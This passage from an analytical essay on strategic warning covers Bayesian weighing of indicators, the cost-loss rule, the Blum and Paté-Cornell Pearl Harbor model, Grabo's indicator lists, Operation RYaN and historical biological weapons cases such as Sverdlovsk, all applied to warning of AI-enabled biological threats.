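Analysts should also count a sign's absence as evidence. If the service looks for the indicator and does not find it, the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22. The probability then falls from the 2% base rate to less than 0.5%. This works only if somebody has looked properly. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recommends combining a risk analysis with a signal's rates of false positives and false negatives, and adds that an organisation also needs channels to pass on the result and the means to react to it.

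### A second sign, or the same one twice

Suppose the service finds another sign, which also appears in 80% of groups that are a threat and 10% of harmless ones. If the two signs are independent, analysts can multiply the odds by eight again. Independent here means that, among the threats, groups with and without the first sign are equally likely to show the second, and that the same holds among the harmless groups.

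A warning sign that only repeats an earlier one adds no evidence. If a second informant repeats what the first told him, his report will arrive whether or not the threat is real, so its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is one.

| Base rate | After one sign | After two independent signs | After one sign and a copy of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% | 14% |
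| 10% | 47% | 88% | 47% |

An analyst who mistakes a copy for independent evidence would put the probability of a threat at 57% when it should be 14%. Most real evidence falls between a pure copy and fully independent evidence. If several AI developers tested their models on the same biology questions, for example, their results would be partly copies of one another. Suppose that, among groups already showing the first sign, the second appears in 90% of those that are a threat and 50% of those that are not. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 (90 divided by 50) and raises the probability of a threat from 14% to 23%. Analysts need to judge how much more probable the new evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not, given the evidence they already have.

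Blum and Paté-Cornell deal with this problem by treating dependent sources as one source. They also revise their trust in a source's earlier reports whenever it reports again, so catching a spy in one lie lowers their trust in everything he has said before. The method requires analysts to know where each report came from, which secrecy can prevent.

Adding more agencies doesn't necessarily help either. Chan doubted that a more pluralistic intelligence community would solve the problems blamed for past surprises, and thought it might compound them. More agencies could, for instance, produce more false alarms. If five agencies work independently and each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five instead rely on the same informant, officials may mistake five repetitions of one claim for strong confirmation.

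### When a response is worth its cost

Whether a probability justifies acting depends on the action. A 14% chance of rain may not justify cancelling a picnic, but it would justify packing an umbrella.

To find the general rule, compare acting with doing nothing. If the threat is unreal, acting is the mistake, and the extra cost of a false alarm is what acting costs beyond staying quiet. If the threat is real, doing nothing is the mistake, and the extra cost of a miss is what doing nothing costs beyond acting. Let q be the probability of the threat after the evidence. Acting is better on average when

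q × extra cost of a miss > (1 − q) × extra cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by (1 − q) and by the extra cost of a miss gives

q / (1 − q) > extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss

The left side is the odds after the evidence. By Bayes' rule, these equal the likelihood ratio times p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule for acting:

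likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss)

A warning needs stronger evidence when the threat is rarer or a false alarm would do more harm. That harm can include a loss of trust that makes people ignore the next warning.

A simpler rule applies when a response costs the same amount, C, whether or not the threat is real. Let L be the loss it would avoid if the threat is real. Acting costs C for certain, and doing nothing costs q × L on average, so acting is worthwhile when

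q > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, and C / L is the decision threshold. L includes only the damage the response would prevent. If a vaccine would save half the people an attack would otherwise kill, L includes only those lives.

In the invented example, the service might ask local hospitals to look out for unusual illnesses. If this costs 1 unit for every 100 units of loss it would avoid, its threshold is 1%. Vaccinating a whole city might cost 30 units for every 100, so its threshold would be 30%. The base rate determines how much evidence is needed to reach each threshold.

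| Base rate | Hospital alert (1% threshold) | Vaccination (30% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Worthwhile after one sign | Not worthwhile even after two signs |
| 2% | Worthwhile before any sign | Worthwhile after two independent signs |
| 10% | Worthwhile before any sign | Worthwhile after one sign |

At a base rate of 0.2%, about 62 harmless groups show the indicator for every group that is a threat. The hospital alert is cheap enough to be worth its cost even at this rate, because it breaks even at 99 false alarms for each real threat. Vaccination is not worth its cost here, because it breaks even at just over two false alarms for each real threat.

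One warning level therefore can't serve both measures well. If the service has graded evidence with a d′ of 2.12, like the radar operator's, and the base rate is 2%, the best cut-off for the hospital alert catches 92% of real threats and flags 23% of harmless groups. The best cut-off for vaccination catches only 35% of real threats and flags 0.6% of harmless groups. With such a rare threat and such an expensive response, any other cut-off for vaccination would cost more on average, even though a service that missed 65% of real threats would look incompetent at an inquiry.

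The rule assumes that decision-makers care only about average costs, but a government might reasonably pay more than the average loss to rule out a catastrophe it could not recover from. The probability, the cost and the loss must also all refer to the same period, because a 2% chance over one year justifies different spending from a 2% chance over ten years.

### Warning now or waiting

The cost-loss rule compares acting with never acting, but officials can often wait for more evidence. Suppose the base rate is 10%, the service has found one sign, and vaccination costs 30 units and would prevent a loss of 100. The sign raises the probability to 47%, well above the 30% threshold for acting.

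Vaccinating at once costs 30 units. If officials instead wait for a second independent sign before vaccinating, there is a 43% chance that it will appear and they will vaccinate, which adds about 13 units to the expected cost. There is also a 9% chance that the threat is real but the second sign never appears, which adds about 9. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of about 22 units, saving about 8 on average.

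That saving assumes the attack will not come first. If a real threat has more than about a 29% chance of striking before officials can see the second sign and act on it, they should vaccinate at once. Waiting is also pointless if the evidence will not improve. Cynthia Grabo described a widely held belief that evidence improves as an attack approaches, so intelligence services will give their most definite warnings in the last hours or days. Pearl Harbor does not fit this belief well, because the Japanese carriers stopped transmitting before they attacked.

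Blum and Paté-Cornell built a model of the choice between warning now and waiting. When a new signal arrives, an analyst updates the probability of each possible state of the crisis. She projects these probabilities forward to estimate when an attack might come. She then compares the expected loss from giving an alert now with the expected loss from giving it at each later time. If alerting now has the lowest expected loss, she gives the alert. Otherwise she waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

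In the model, waiting postpones the cost of the response and may bring new information. It is also dangerous, because the response needs a minimum amount of time. An alert that leaves less than that counts as a miss, however accurate it is.

### The model at Pearl Harbor

Blum and Paté-Cornell tested their model on the ten days before the Japanese attack. They divided a map of the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance a fast fleet could cover in a day. The unknown state was the triangle that held the Japanese carriers, and each time step lasted half a day. The carriers started in home waters, where American intelligence had last placed them on 26 November.

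They drew the initial probabilities from documents of the time. Given the breakdown of diplomatic talks and reports of Japanese task forces forming, they gave Manila Bay an 85.5% chance of being the carriers' next target and Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, a 9.5% chance. They could not tell in advance whether the carriers had orders to go straight to the target or might stop on the way.

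The only signal was radio silence. They estimated an 80% chance of silence if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the ocean, 50% if they were near a likely target, and 20% if they were near Japan's island bases in the Pacific, where American analysts expected heavy radio traffic. They also allowed for the possibility that the American listening stations were not working, in which case silence would reveal nothing about where the carriers were. As the silence continued, an imminent attack on Manila Bay became less likely and a direct voyage to Oahu became more likely.

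On 6 December, the model's estimated probability of a raid on Oahu within the next seven days was still only 2.5%. But the model had produced an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that the fleet needed two days to respond.

The alert came so early, and at such a low probability, because they assumed that an alert on Oahu would cost one hundred-thousandth as much as an attack without warning. Under the simple cost-loss rule, that ratio would justify acting at a probability of 0.001%. They found no record of what American commanders thought these costs were, and concede that their own figures are "justified only by the authors' sense of history". The date of 2 December is therefore weak evidence that the Navy should have warned Hawaii that day. Assuming a higher cost for sending the fleet to sea, or a smaller loss from an attack, could have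 delayed the alert or removed it.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, an officer who reported only the most probable target would have named Manila Bay, but a commander deciding whether to move his ships also needed to know about the threat to Oahu. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model gave roughly a half per cent chance, on 5 December, of losing the Pacific Fleet within four days, and they argue that even a chance that small was a serious risk.

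The model is less suited to a threat that may never arrive. It assumes that a crisis will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never truly false. That was reasonable in December 1941, when American leaders thought war with Japan was inevitable, but it would be a poor assumption for AI-enabled biological weapons. Blum and Paté-Cornell consider the model better for tactical than for strategic warning, partly because it can give alerts only for crises that somebody has already imagined. It also takes a lot of work. The Pearl Harbor example required about 14,000 numerical judgements, although simple rules generated most of them.

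### When nobody knows the base rate

No records can supply a base rate for AI-enabled biological attacks the way police records can for burglaries. Expert estimates of biological risk are judgements rather than counts, so a critic can fairly object that Bayes' rule merely turns one guess into another that looks more scientific.

Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their model "will never inform an analyst" that the probabilities she put into it are wrong. Ten days of radio silence were not enough to overcome a strong initial belief about where the carriers were going. When they replaced their initial probabilities with equal ones for every target, the estimated chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December fell from 71% to 16%.

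Trying a range of base rates can show which decisions depend on the estimate. In the invented example, the estimates run from 0.2% to 10%. After one sign, the hospital alert is worthwhile at either rate, so people who disagree about the base rate can still agree to pay for it. Vaccination is worthwhile at 10% but not at 0.2%, so it needs more argument or evidence before anyone commits to it.

Officials can also work backwards from the decision to find the base rate above which vaccination becomes worthwhile. That threshold is about 5% with one sign and about 0.7% with two independent signs. Experts who could never agree on an exact base rate may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

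A range of base rates does not settle what to do when the decision depends on which estimate planners use. They would vaccinate after one sign if they used the highest estimate, but not if they used the lowest. Averaging the estimates does not resolve this, because someone still has to justify the weights. If 0.2%, 2% and 10% get equal weight, the average base rate is about 4%, which is too low for vaccination. If the 10% estimate gets twice the weight of each of the others, the average rises to about 5.6%, which is high enough.

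The likelihood ratio may be as uncertain as the base rate. Without past cases, nobody can check that an indicator appears in 80% of real threats, though analysts can observe how often it appears in harmless activity. Suppose the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, instead of exactly 10%. The probability of a threat after one sign would then range from 0.8% to 64%. The lower figure is below the 1% threshold, so even the hospital alert would not be worthwhile at the low end of the range.

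A range also does not protect against leaving out a threat. Blum and Paté-Cornell took their list of Japanese objectives from a July 1941 Army analysis that did not mention Hawaii. They added Hawaii as a possible target because other reports had cautioned that Japan might act "unpredictably". If they hadn't added it, the probability of an attack on Hawaii would have started at zero, and radio silence could not have raised it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

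## Choosing what to watch

Analysts can weigh a sign only if somebody has looked for it, so they need to decide in advance what to watch. Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing actions that the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Each item was an indicator, which is an observable event chosen in advance because it should become more likely if the threat is developing.

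*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) gives the fullest account of how to build and use such a list. Grabo specialised in warning from 1949 until she retired in 1980, and the book condenses her classified handbook from the early 1970s.

### Building an indicator list

The analyst starts with the feared event, such as an invasion, and works back to what the attacker would have to do first. Any army must at least supply its troops, move or alert them, and order them to attack. The country's military doctrine adds detail, because staff officers tend to do what they were trained to do. Its conduct in a recent crisis is an even better guide, especially if the crisis ended in war, since analysts then know that the preparations were real. Analysts can break a general item such as "mobilisation of manpower" into a dozen specific ones. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* proposes a newer forecasting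 technique that also has analysts list the steps or conditions that must precede an event.

Each step then needs a trace that somebody could observe. An order to attack leaves almost none, whereas several divisions on the move fill roads and railways. Grabo wanted to keep an item on the list even if collectors would probably miss it, because they might get lucky. She also wanted short lists for particular cities and regions, so that collectors would know exactly where to look.

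To recognise an unusual event, analysts need to know what is normal. If a country's law lets the army recall reservists for no more than three months in peacetime, a fourth month of service may mean the government has secretly passed wartime decrees. Grabo warned that analysts often know less about normal conditions than they appear to. By her estimate, things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who reports every day that all is normal will usually be right, even with no information. Readers may wrongly conclude that the analyst would notice a change. In August 1961, Western intelligence had better sources in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world, but the closing of the border through the city took it almost completely by surprise.

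The analyst next ranks the traces by how well they distinguish preparation for an attack from other activity. Grabo judges this by how rare an event is in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. Full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to field commanders pass this test easily, but hostile broadcasts often fail it. North Korea's propaganda against the United States was so violent for so many years that analysts could learn almost nothing from another violent broadcast. Expense also helps to separate real preparations from bluff, because calling up half a million reservists costs a government far more than threatening its neighbour.

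Ranking by lead time is harder. Early lists sorted preparations into long-range, intermediate and short-range, which implied that analysts could use them to tell how much time was left before an attack. The agencies later dropped these categories as misleading, because a government can finish its last-minute preparations and then wait for months, or compress all its preparations into a few days. Lead time still matters, since a trace that appears after the last chance to respond is useless for strategic warning. But very early traces tend to be ambiguous, as when a programme to build submarines gives years of notice without showing that anyone intends to use them.

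Finally, the analyst reviews the evidence as a whole. Grabo thought that merely ticking off items had never produced a warning. She preferred a chronology that arranges every odd event by the date it happened rather than the date the report arrived. Reports of a change in propaganda and a secret call-up of reservists may reach different offices weeks apart, and only a chronology will show that both began on the same day and so may reflect a single decision.

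Critics objected that chronologies encourage analysts to connect events that merely happened at the same time. Grabo accepted that this complaint could be fair, but replied that investigators nearly always find after a crisis that more of the information was relevant than people had thought. Her reply could be criticized for relying on hindsight.

The review should also distinguish signs that collectors looked for and did not find from signs they could not have seen. A report of "no troop movements" is evidence against an attack if the collector watched the main railways, but not if he stayed in the capital.

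### The build-up to Czechoslovakia

In January 1968, Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party. Under him, the party allowed more freedom of speech and handed some of its authority to the national assembly (CIA, 2009). Soviet leaders spent the summer deciding how to respond while their army prepared to invade. The table lists some of the steps in an invasion and the traces they left, which come mostly from Grabo's account.

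| Step | Trace in 1968 | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bring units up to strength | The Soviet government announced call-ups in July, but American intelligence had missed an earlier one in May | A large exercise |
| Move divisions into position | Travellers saw Soviet columns entering Poland in late July | Pressure on the Czechoslovak government |
| Supply the troops | Supply movements stayed heavy into August, under the name of an exercise | A real supply exercise |
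| Take the decision | Soviet leaders cut short their holidays in August to meet | Further argument about what to do |

American analysts disagreed about how to report the movements into Poland. Those who kept the order of battle, the official record of foreign military units, would not add a division until they had identified it. The warning analysts were willing to report that substantial forces were arriving, based on reports from half a dozen travellers and from Western observers who had found two assembly areas near Warsaw. By early August, about 11 or 12 Soviet divisions were in Poland, compared with the usual two, a number that even the warning analysts would hardly have believed at the time.

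The two groups applied different cut-offs to the same evidence. A strict standard of proof keeps errors out of the record, but the delay it causes, which seldom matters in peacetime, can be dangerous in a crisis. Grabo writes that in 1950 the same standard held back warning of a Chinese build-up in Manchuria for at least six weeks, in the months before China entered the Korean War.

The build-up also shows why analysts stopped using their lists to predict dates. Some of the units that invaded had moved to the border on 7 and 8 May, and the army reportedly issued ammunition to one regiment on 9 May, then took it back. By about 1 August the deployments looked largely complete, and American intelligence judged that the troops were ready. When Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders then reached a shaky agreement, the analysts watched less closely, although the forces stayed in place and kept preparing.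 They invaded on the night of 20 August. Such delays are common. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with planned dates, in which about 44% started late and 5% early.

Accounts differ on how clearly the agencies warned of the invasion. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* draws on about 500 released CIA documents. They show that the agency reported on 2 August that an invasion could come two weeks later. On 20 August it suggested that the Soviet leaders' sudden meeting was probably connected with an invasion, but President Lyndon Johnson disagreed. Grabo recalls that the agencies clearly described the Soviet Union's ability to invade but put off judging whether it would, apparently because they expected better evidence if an attack was near. The accounts could both be true if some CIA reports were bolder than the agencies' joint judgement. Neither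 source is neutral, since the CIA released the documents itself and Grabo was defending her own method.

To get from preparations to intentions, Grabo suggested five questions:

1. Is the leadership committed to its objective?
2. Could military action achieve it?
3. Does the country have the forces, or is it building them up?
4. Have its other options run out?
5. Is the risk tolerable?

Grabo answered yes to all five questions for the Soviet Union in August 1968, when it invaded Czechoslovakia. The questions work less well when analysts misunderstand what the other side wants. Before Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli analysts thought Egypt was too weak to win, so they would have answered no to the question about forces. They were largely right about Egypt's army, but President Anwar Sadat expected even an unsuccessful attack to bring him political gains. The questions also would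 not have predicted that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba in 1962, because the risk was so high. Grabo applied the questions to all these cases afterwards, so their fit with Czechoslovakia does not show how well they would have worked at the time.

### Operation RYaN

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a long list of indicators for Operation RYaN, which was meant to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. The name came from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984–85 with 292 indicators, many of them about activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. A translated version, Wilson Center's *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), also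 covers civil defence, the economy and the work of Western intelligence services. According to Unredacted (2014), the KGB received money for 300 new posts to run the operation.

The catalogue resembles one of Grabo's lists. It starts with a feared event and works back to the preparations for it, then to the traces those preparations would leave. But a list this long will produce alarms even in quiet times. If each of the 292 signs appeared by chance in 5% of months, about 15 would appear in an ordinary month. An officer could report all 15 accurately without giving Moscow any reason to expect an attack.

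The reports may not have been accurate either. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers abroad sent in alarming information they themselves did not believe, because Moscow had told them to look for it. The reports worried officials in Moscow, who asked for more. By his account, headquarters also knew little about normal life in Britain. It asked the London office to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

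A report that officers would send whether or not an attack is coming adds no evidence, even if the sign it describes would be strong evidence of an attack. An intelligence service can reduce this problem by asking for routine counts, such as the number of cars outside a ministry every Tuesday night, instead of reports of suspicious activity. It can also add decoys to the list of signs to watch for, choosing ones that have nothing to do with an attack. If reports of the decoys rise as fast as reports of the real indicators, the officers are probably responding to pressure from headquarters.

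The claim that collectors told Moscow what it wanted to hear rests heavily on Gordievsky's account. Notes of meetings between the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service, give it some support. Unredacted reads them as a hint that the Stasi, and perhaps the KGB too, worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" in the operation.

Historians also disagree about how dangerous RYaN was. Unredacted argues that it added to the risk of nuclear war by miscalculation in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) argues that RYaN was not yet operating during the exercise and that there was no nuclear crisis. If that is right, RYaN was still a badly designed warning system, but it did not nearly start a war.

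### Checking against other explanations

KGB officers had a long list of signs that would fit an attack, but they also needed to ask what else would explain each sign. Analysts can do this using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. They list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. For each piece of evidence, they judge whether it is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has no diagnostic value, so they can set it aside. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour, and check whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.

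A table for Czechoslovakia in mid-August 1968 might look like this:

| Evidence | Invasion | Threat to win concessions | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet divisions have moved to the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Some units have stayed there for three months | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Preparations have continued since the agreement with Prague | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent | Inconsistent |

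The movement of divisions to the border does not help to choose between the explanations, even though it looks the most alarming. The preparations after the agreement are more useful, though an analyst could argue that the Soviet Union was only keeping up the pressure. The table makes that disagreement easy to find, and it suggests looking next for something the Soviet army would do before an invasion but would not bother to do for a threat.

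Dhami and colleagues point out that the method's results can depart from those of Bayes' rule when one explanation is much more probable than the others from the start. In the earlier example of the security service, an analyst who marked the purchase of laboratory equipment as consistent with a threat and inconsistent with harmless activity would favour the threat, even though its probability was only 14%. Judging the evidence row by row also discourages analysts from asking whether two items partly repeat each other.

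American and British intelligence handbooks recommend the method, but researchers have seldom tested it. Grabo's book notes a 2000 experiment by Robert Folker in which analysts worked on two historical scenarios, and those familiar with structured methods did better. Later tests have been less favourable.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a problem with a known answer, either with or without the method. The analysts who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. Evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and there was some sign that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

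*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Simple arithmetic helped more than the training did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then combining the estimates of several analysts, cut the average error by more than half. The two papers probably describe the same analysts, and if so, they count as a single test.

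Evidence in real cases varies in reliability, so Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave participants information from better and worse sources. Those who used the method were no better than a control group at keeping their probabilities consistent. In another experiment, the version that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British analysts had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. An American experiment found that the method reduced bias, but only among people without professional experience of analysis.

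These results are a good reason not to rely on the method for probabilities, but they are less informative about its value in choosing indicators. The experimenters generally supplied the explanations and the evidence, so they did not test whether the table helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, or a sign that would distinguish two explanations. The trained analysts did better at judging which information is useful, which was the task closest to choosing indicators.

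### Threats with no precedent

Analysts can work back from an invasion to the steps it requires because armies have carried out many invasions. For a new use of a new technology, they may not know the steps, and so may be unable to list the traces those steps would leave. AI-enabled biological weapons fall between these cases, because past weapons programmes show some of the steps but not how AI might change them.

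*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, offers a framework for such threats. It defines a strategic technological surprise as an unexpected development that overturns planners' basic assumptions, changes a field of strategic importance and demands a major response, and it distinguishes six kinds. The first two columns of the table come from the paper. The third suggests what analysts might watch in each case.

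| Kind of surprise | Example | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary science | The discovery of prions in 1982, which challenged the belief that infection requires DNA or RNA | Whether other laboratories can repeat a surprising result |
| Unexpected timing | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949 | Progress on the step that experts consider hardest |
| A new use | Hobby drones that drop grenades in Ukraine | How people outside the intended market modify a product |
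| Fast or wide adoption | Smartphones and large language models | Prices and numbers of users |
| Delayed side effects | Asbestos, a useful material that turned out to cause cancer | Long-term studies of health and the environment |
| Several technologies combining | The internet, once people had personal computers and smartphones | The cost of whichever component is still missing |

Langan Riekhof and Lin think governments are now more likely to miss how people will use a technology than to miss the technology itself. Scientific papers, patents and commercial activity give plenty of notice of new inventions. An agency that watches only laboratories could therefore miss a dangerous use of an invention it had seen coming. They recommend scanning these sources continuously, questioning old assumptions, and having scientists and engineers work out what a rival could do with the resources it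 has.

Their main case is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose 2025 release of an AI model called R1 shocked American policymakers. They had assumed that Chinese companies could not compete without the most advanced chips, but DeepSeek's engineers partly got round this limit by fitting their software closely to the chips they had. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the release did not shock most AI researchers, who had followed Chinese work in the open literature. On this account, the officials needed regular conversations with people who could already read the signs more than they needed another list of signs.

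The paper presents its framework as provisional and does not test whether people who use it are surprised less often. The framework's categories are broad enough to fit almost any invention in hindsight. It is most useful as a set of prompts for analysts who have been thinking about only one kind of surprise.

### Scanning the horizon

A horizon scan is an organised way to collect issues that may deserve attention before anyone can write a list of indicators for them. Two published examples in bioengineering are *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), by Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, by Luke Kemp and colleagues.

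The organisers recruit people from different specialities and ask each to propose issues. Participants score the full list privately, and the organisers drop the low-scoring issues. The group then investigates the remaining issues, discusses them at a workshop and scores them again in private. Private scoring makes it harder for a senior or talkative participant to sway the others, while the discussion lets people correct mistakes and share what they know. Each of these scans ended with 20 issues. The later list included the regulation of genomic data, crops for a changing climate and the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain.

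The 2017 group looked for issues that could have a global impact but were still relatively unknown outside the field. A grave but well-known danger could therefore be left out, and an issue on such a list is not necessarily among the most dangerous. The lists also depend on who takes part, which is one reason the organisers of the later scan recruited a larger and more international group.

An agency still has to decide what to do about an issue it understands only vaguely. Igor Ansoff, a management scholar, addressed this problem in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). He wrote it after the 1973 oil crisis, which surprised large companies even though some of their managers had received forecasts of it. Ansoff thought companies waited too long because their planning systems needed precise information. He proposed that they respond in stages as their knowledge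 improved.

He described five stages of knowledge. At first, managers sense only that some threat or opportunity is coming. They then learn its source, and later its likely character, seriousness and timing. Next they can work out possible responses, and finally estimate what those responses would achieve.

The transistor shows how this could look to a company that made vacuum tubes, which transistors replaced. In the early 1940s, its managers might have had a general sense that research on solid materials would change electronics. After Bell Labs built a transistor in 1947, they knew the source of the change but not which products it would affect or how soon. They could make detailed plans only when that became clearer.

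In Ansoff's scheme, a company with a vague sense of threat can monitor its surroundings more closely and examine its own weak points. As the source and shape of the threat emerge, the company can become more flexible, for example by training staff in new skills or avoiding long commitments to one product. Direct action, such as building a new factory, generally has to wait until managers know enough to choose a particular response. The cheaper measures come first, following the same logic as the cost-loss rule.

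Ansoff's scheme is less helpful when a threat develops faster than an organisation can respond. A company that needs five years to build a factory may have to start before it knows the shape of the threat, or accept that it will be late. Organisations also do not always learn about a threat in the order Ansoff describes. The commanders at Pearl Harbor knew the source of the threat but were wrong about its shape.

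### Recognising weak signals in time

Sceptics argue that people recognise weak signals only afterwards, and that historians can always find an early paper or a neglected expert once a technology has changed the world. The DeepSeek case is open to this objection because Langan Riekhof and Lin chose it after the event. Their claim that most AI researchers saw the event coming would be stronger if it rested on dated forecasts.

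A published horizon scan allows a fairer test, because its list is fixed before anyone knows what will happen. *Ten Years On* (William Sutherland and colleagues, 2019) reviewed a 2009 scan of 15 conservation topics. About a third, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Most of the others had smaller effects, and a few had not emerged at all.

The review disproves the strongest version of the objection, since the group did identify some important issues early. It does not show that scanning works better than a cheaper method, such as asking a few well-read specialists for their guesses. Some reviewers had also taken part in the original scan, and whether a topic has become "important" is partly a matter of opinion.

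Reviewers cannot measure what a scan missed from its final list alone. They also need a separate list of the issues that became important over the same decade, compiled by people who had not seen the scan. Organisers can help by publishing the issues they rejected along with the scores. Later reviewers could then tell whether the group ranked an important issue too low or never considered it.

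## Biological weapons warnings that came too late or were wrong

Indicator lists work best against armies, which cannot prepare for war without filling roads, railways and barracks. A biological weapons programme needs far less space and far fewer people. Its laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, and the tanks used to grow bacteria for a weapon look much like those in a brewery or a drug factory.

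The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), which examined American intelligence on Iraq and several other countries, explains that outsiders can learn little about biological weapons work. Satellite images rarely reveal the intent behind a suspected site. Intercepted orders for equipment help only a little, because most of the goods also have legitimate industrial uses.

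Governments can also present a weapons programme as defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits even though it bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. Officials can say that a store of dangerous bacteria is for vaccine research. Managers can divide the weapons work so that few scientists know what their own part is for, which leaves few people who could reveal the programme. Most visible signs therefore have low diagnosticity, meaning they are almost as likely to appear in a country with no weapons programme.

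### Sverdlovsk and Biopreparat

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In October 1979 the CIA considered an accident with a biological weapon one possible explanation but judged the evidence insufficient. As more rumours arrived, analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found possible signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that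 the Soviet defence minister had visited. The United States had held some of this evidence for months, but nobody recognised it until analysts knew from the rumours where to look.

*Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records the joint judgement the agencies had reached by March 1980. The committee rejected other explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme, and saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active biological weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented in part, agreeing that the accident pointed to stocks of a biological weapon but not that the site was still producing it.

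The US government asked Moscow for confidential talks and later accused it publicly of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and refused to let foreign investigators into the city.

The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He had good reasons to doubt it. Most of the reports from Soviet doctors were second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, after Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible".

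Bad meat would have sickened people wherever it was sold, whereas a cloud of spores would have sickened those downwind. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could check which had happened until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city and changed his mind. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

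American analysts had reached the right conclusion partly for a wrong reason. Deaths had continued for nearly two months. Analysts thought airborne spores would kill much faster, so they assumed some victims had also eaten contaminated meat. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling spores.

The size of the release is still disputed. Meselson's team estimated a gram or less, an amount that could have come from defensive research. In 1986 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme, supported the agency's view by saying that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

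Alibek had worked for Biopreparat, which ran weapons research inside nominally civilian institutes. Western governments suspected such a programme throughout the 1980s but greatly underestimated its size. They began to learn the truth in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Alibek later confirmed and extended Pasechnik's account. After the accident, the Soviet government had built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States learned the full extent of the operation there only when an American team visited in 1995.

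American intelligence had therefore warned about the right country and even the right compound, but missed most of the programme. It took insiders to reveal Biopreparat's institutes outside Sverdlovsk, because better analysis of the Sverdlovsk evidence could not have done so. The warning also failed to stop the work, because the United States could protest but could not force an inspection.

### Yellow rain

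In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to its communist allies for use against rebels in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the reports came from the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands who had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that sounded like rain as it fell, and said that vomiting, blisters and bleeding followed. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) gives the reported totals for Laos as 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths by the end of 1981.

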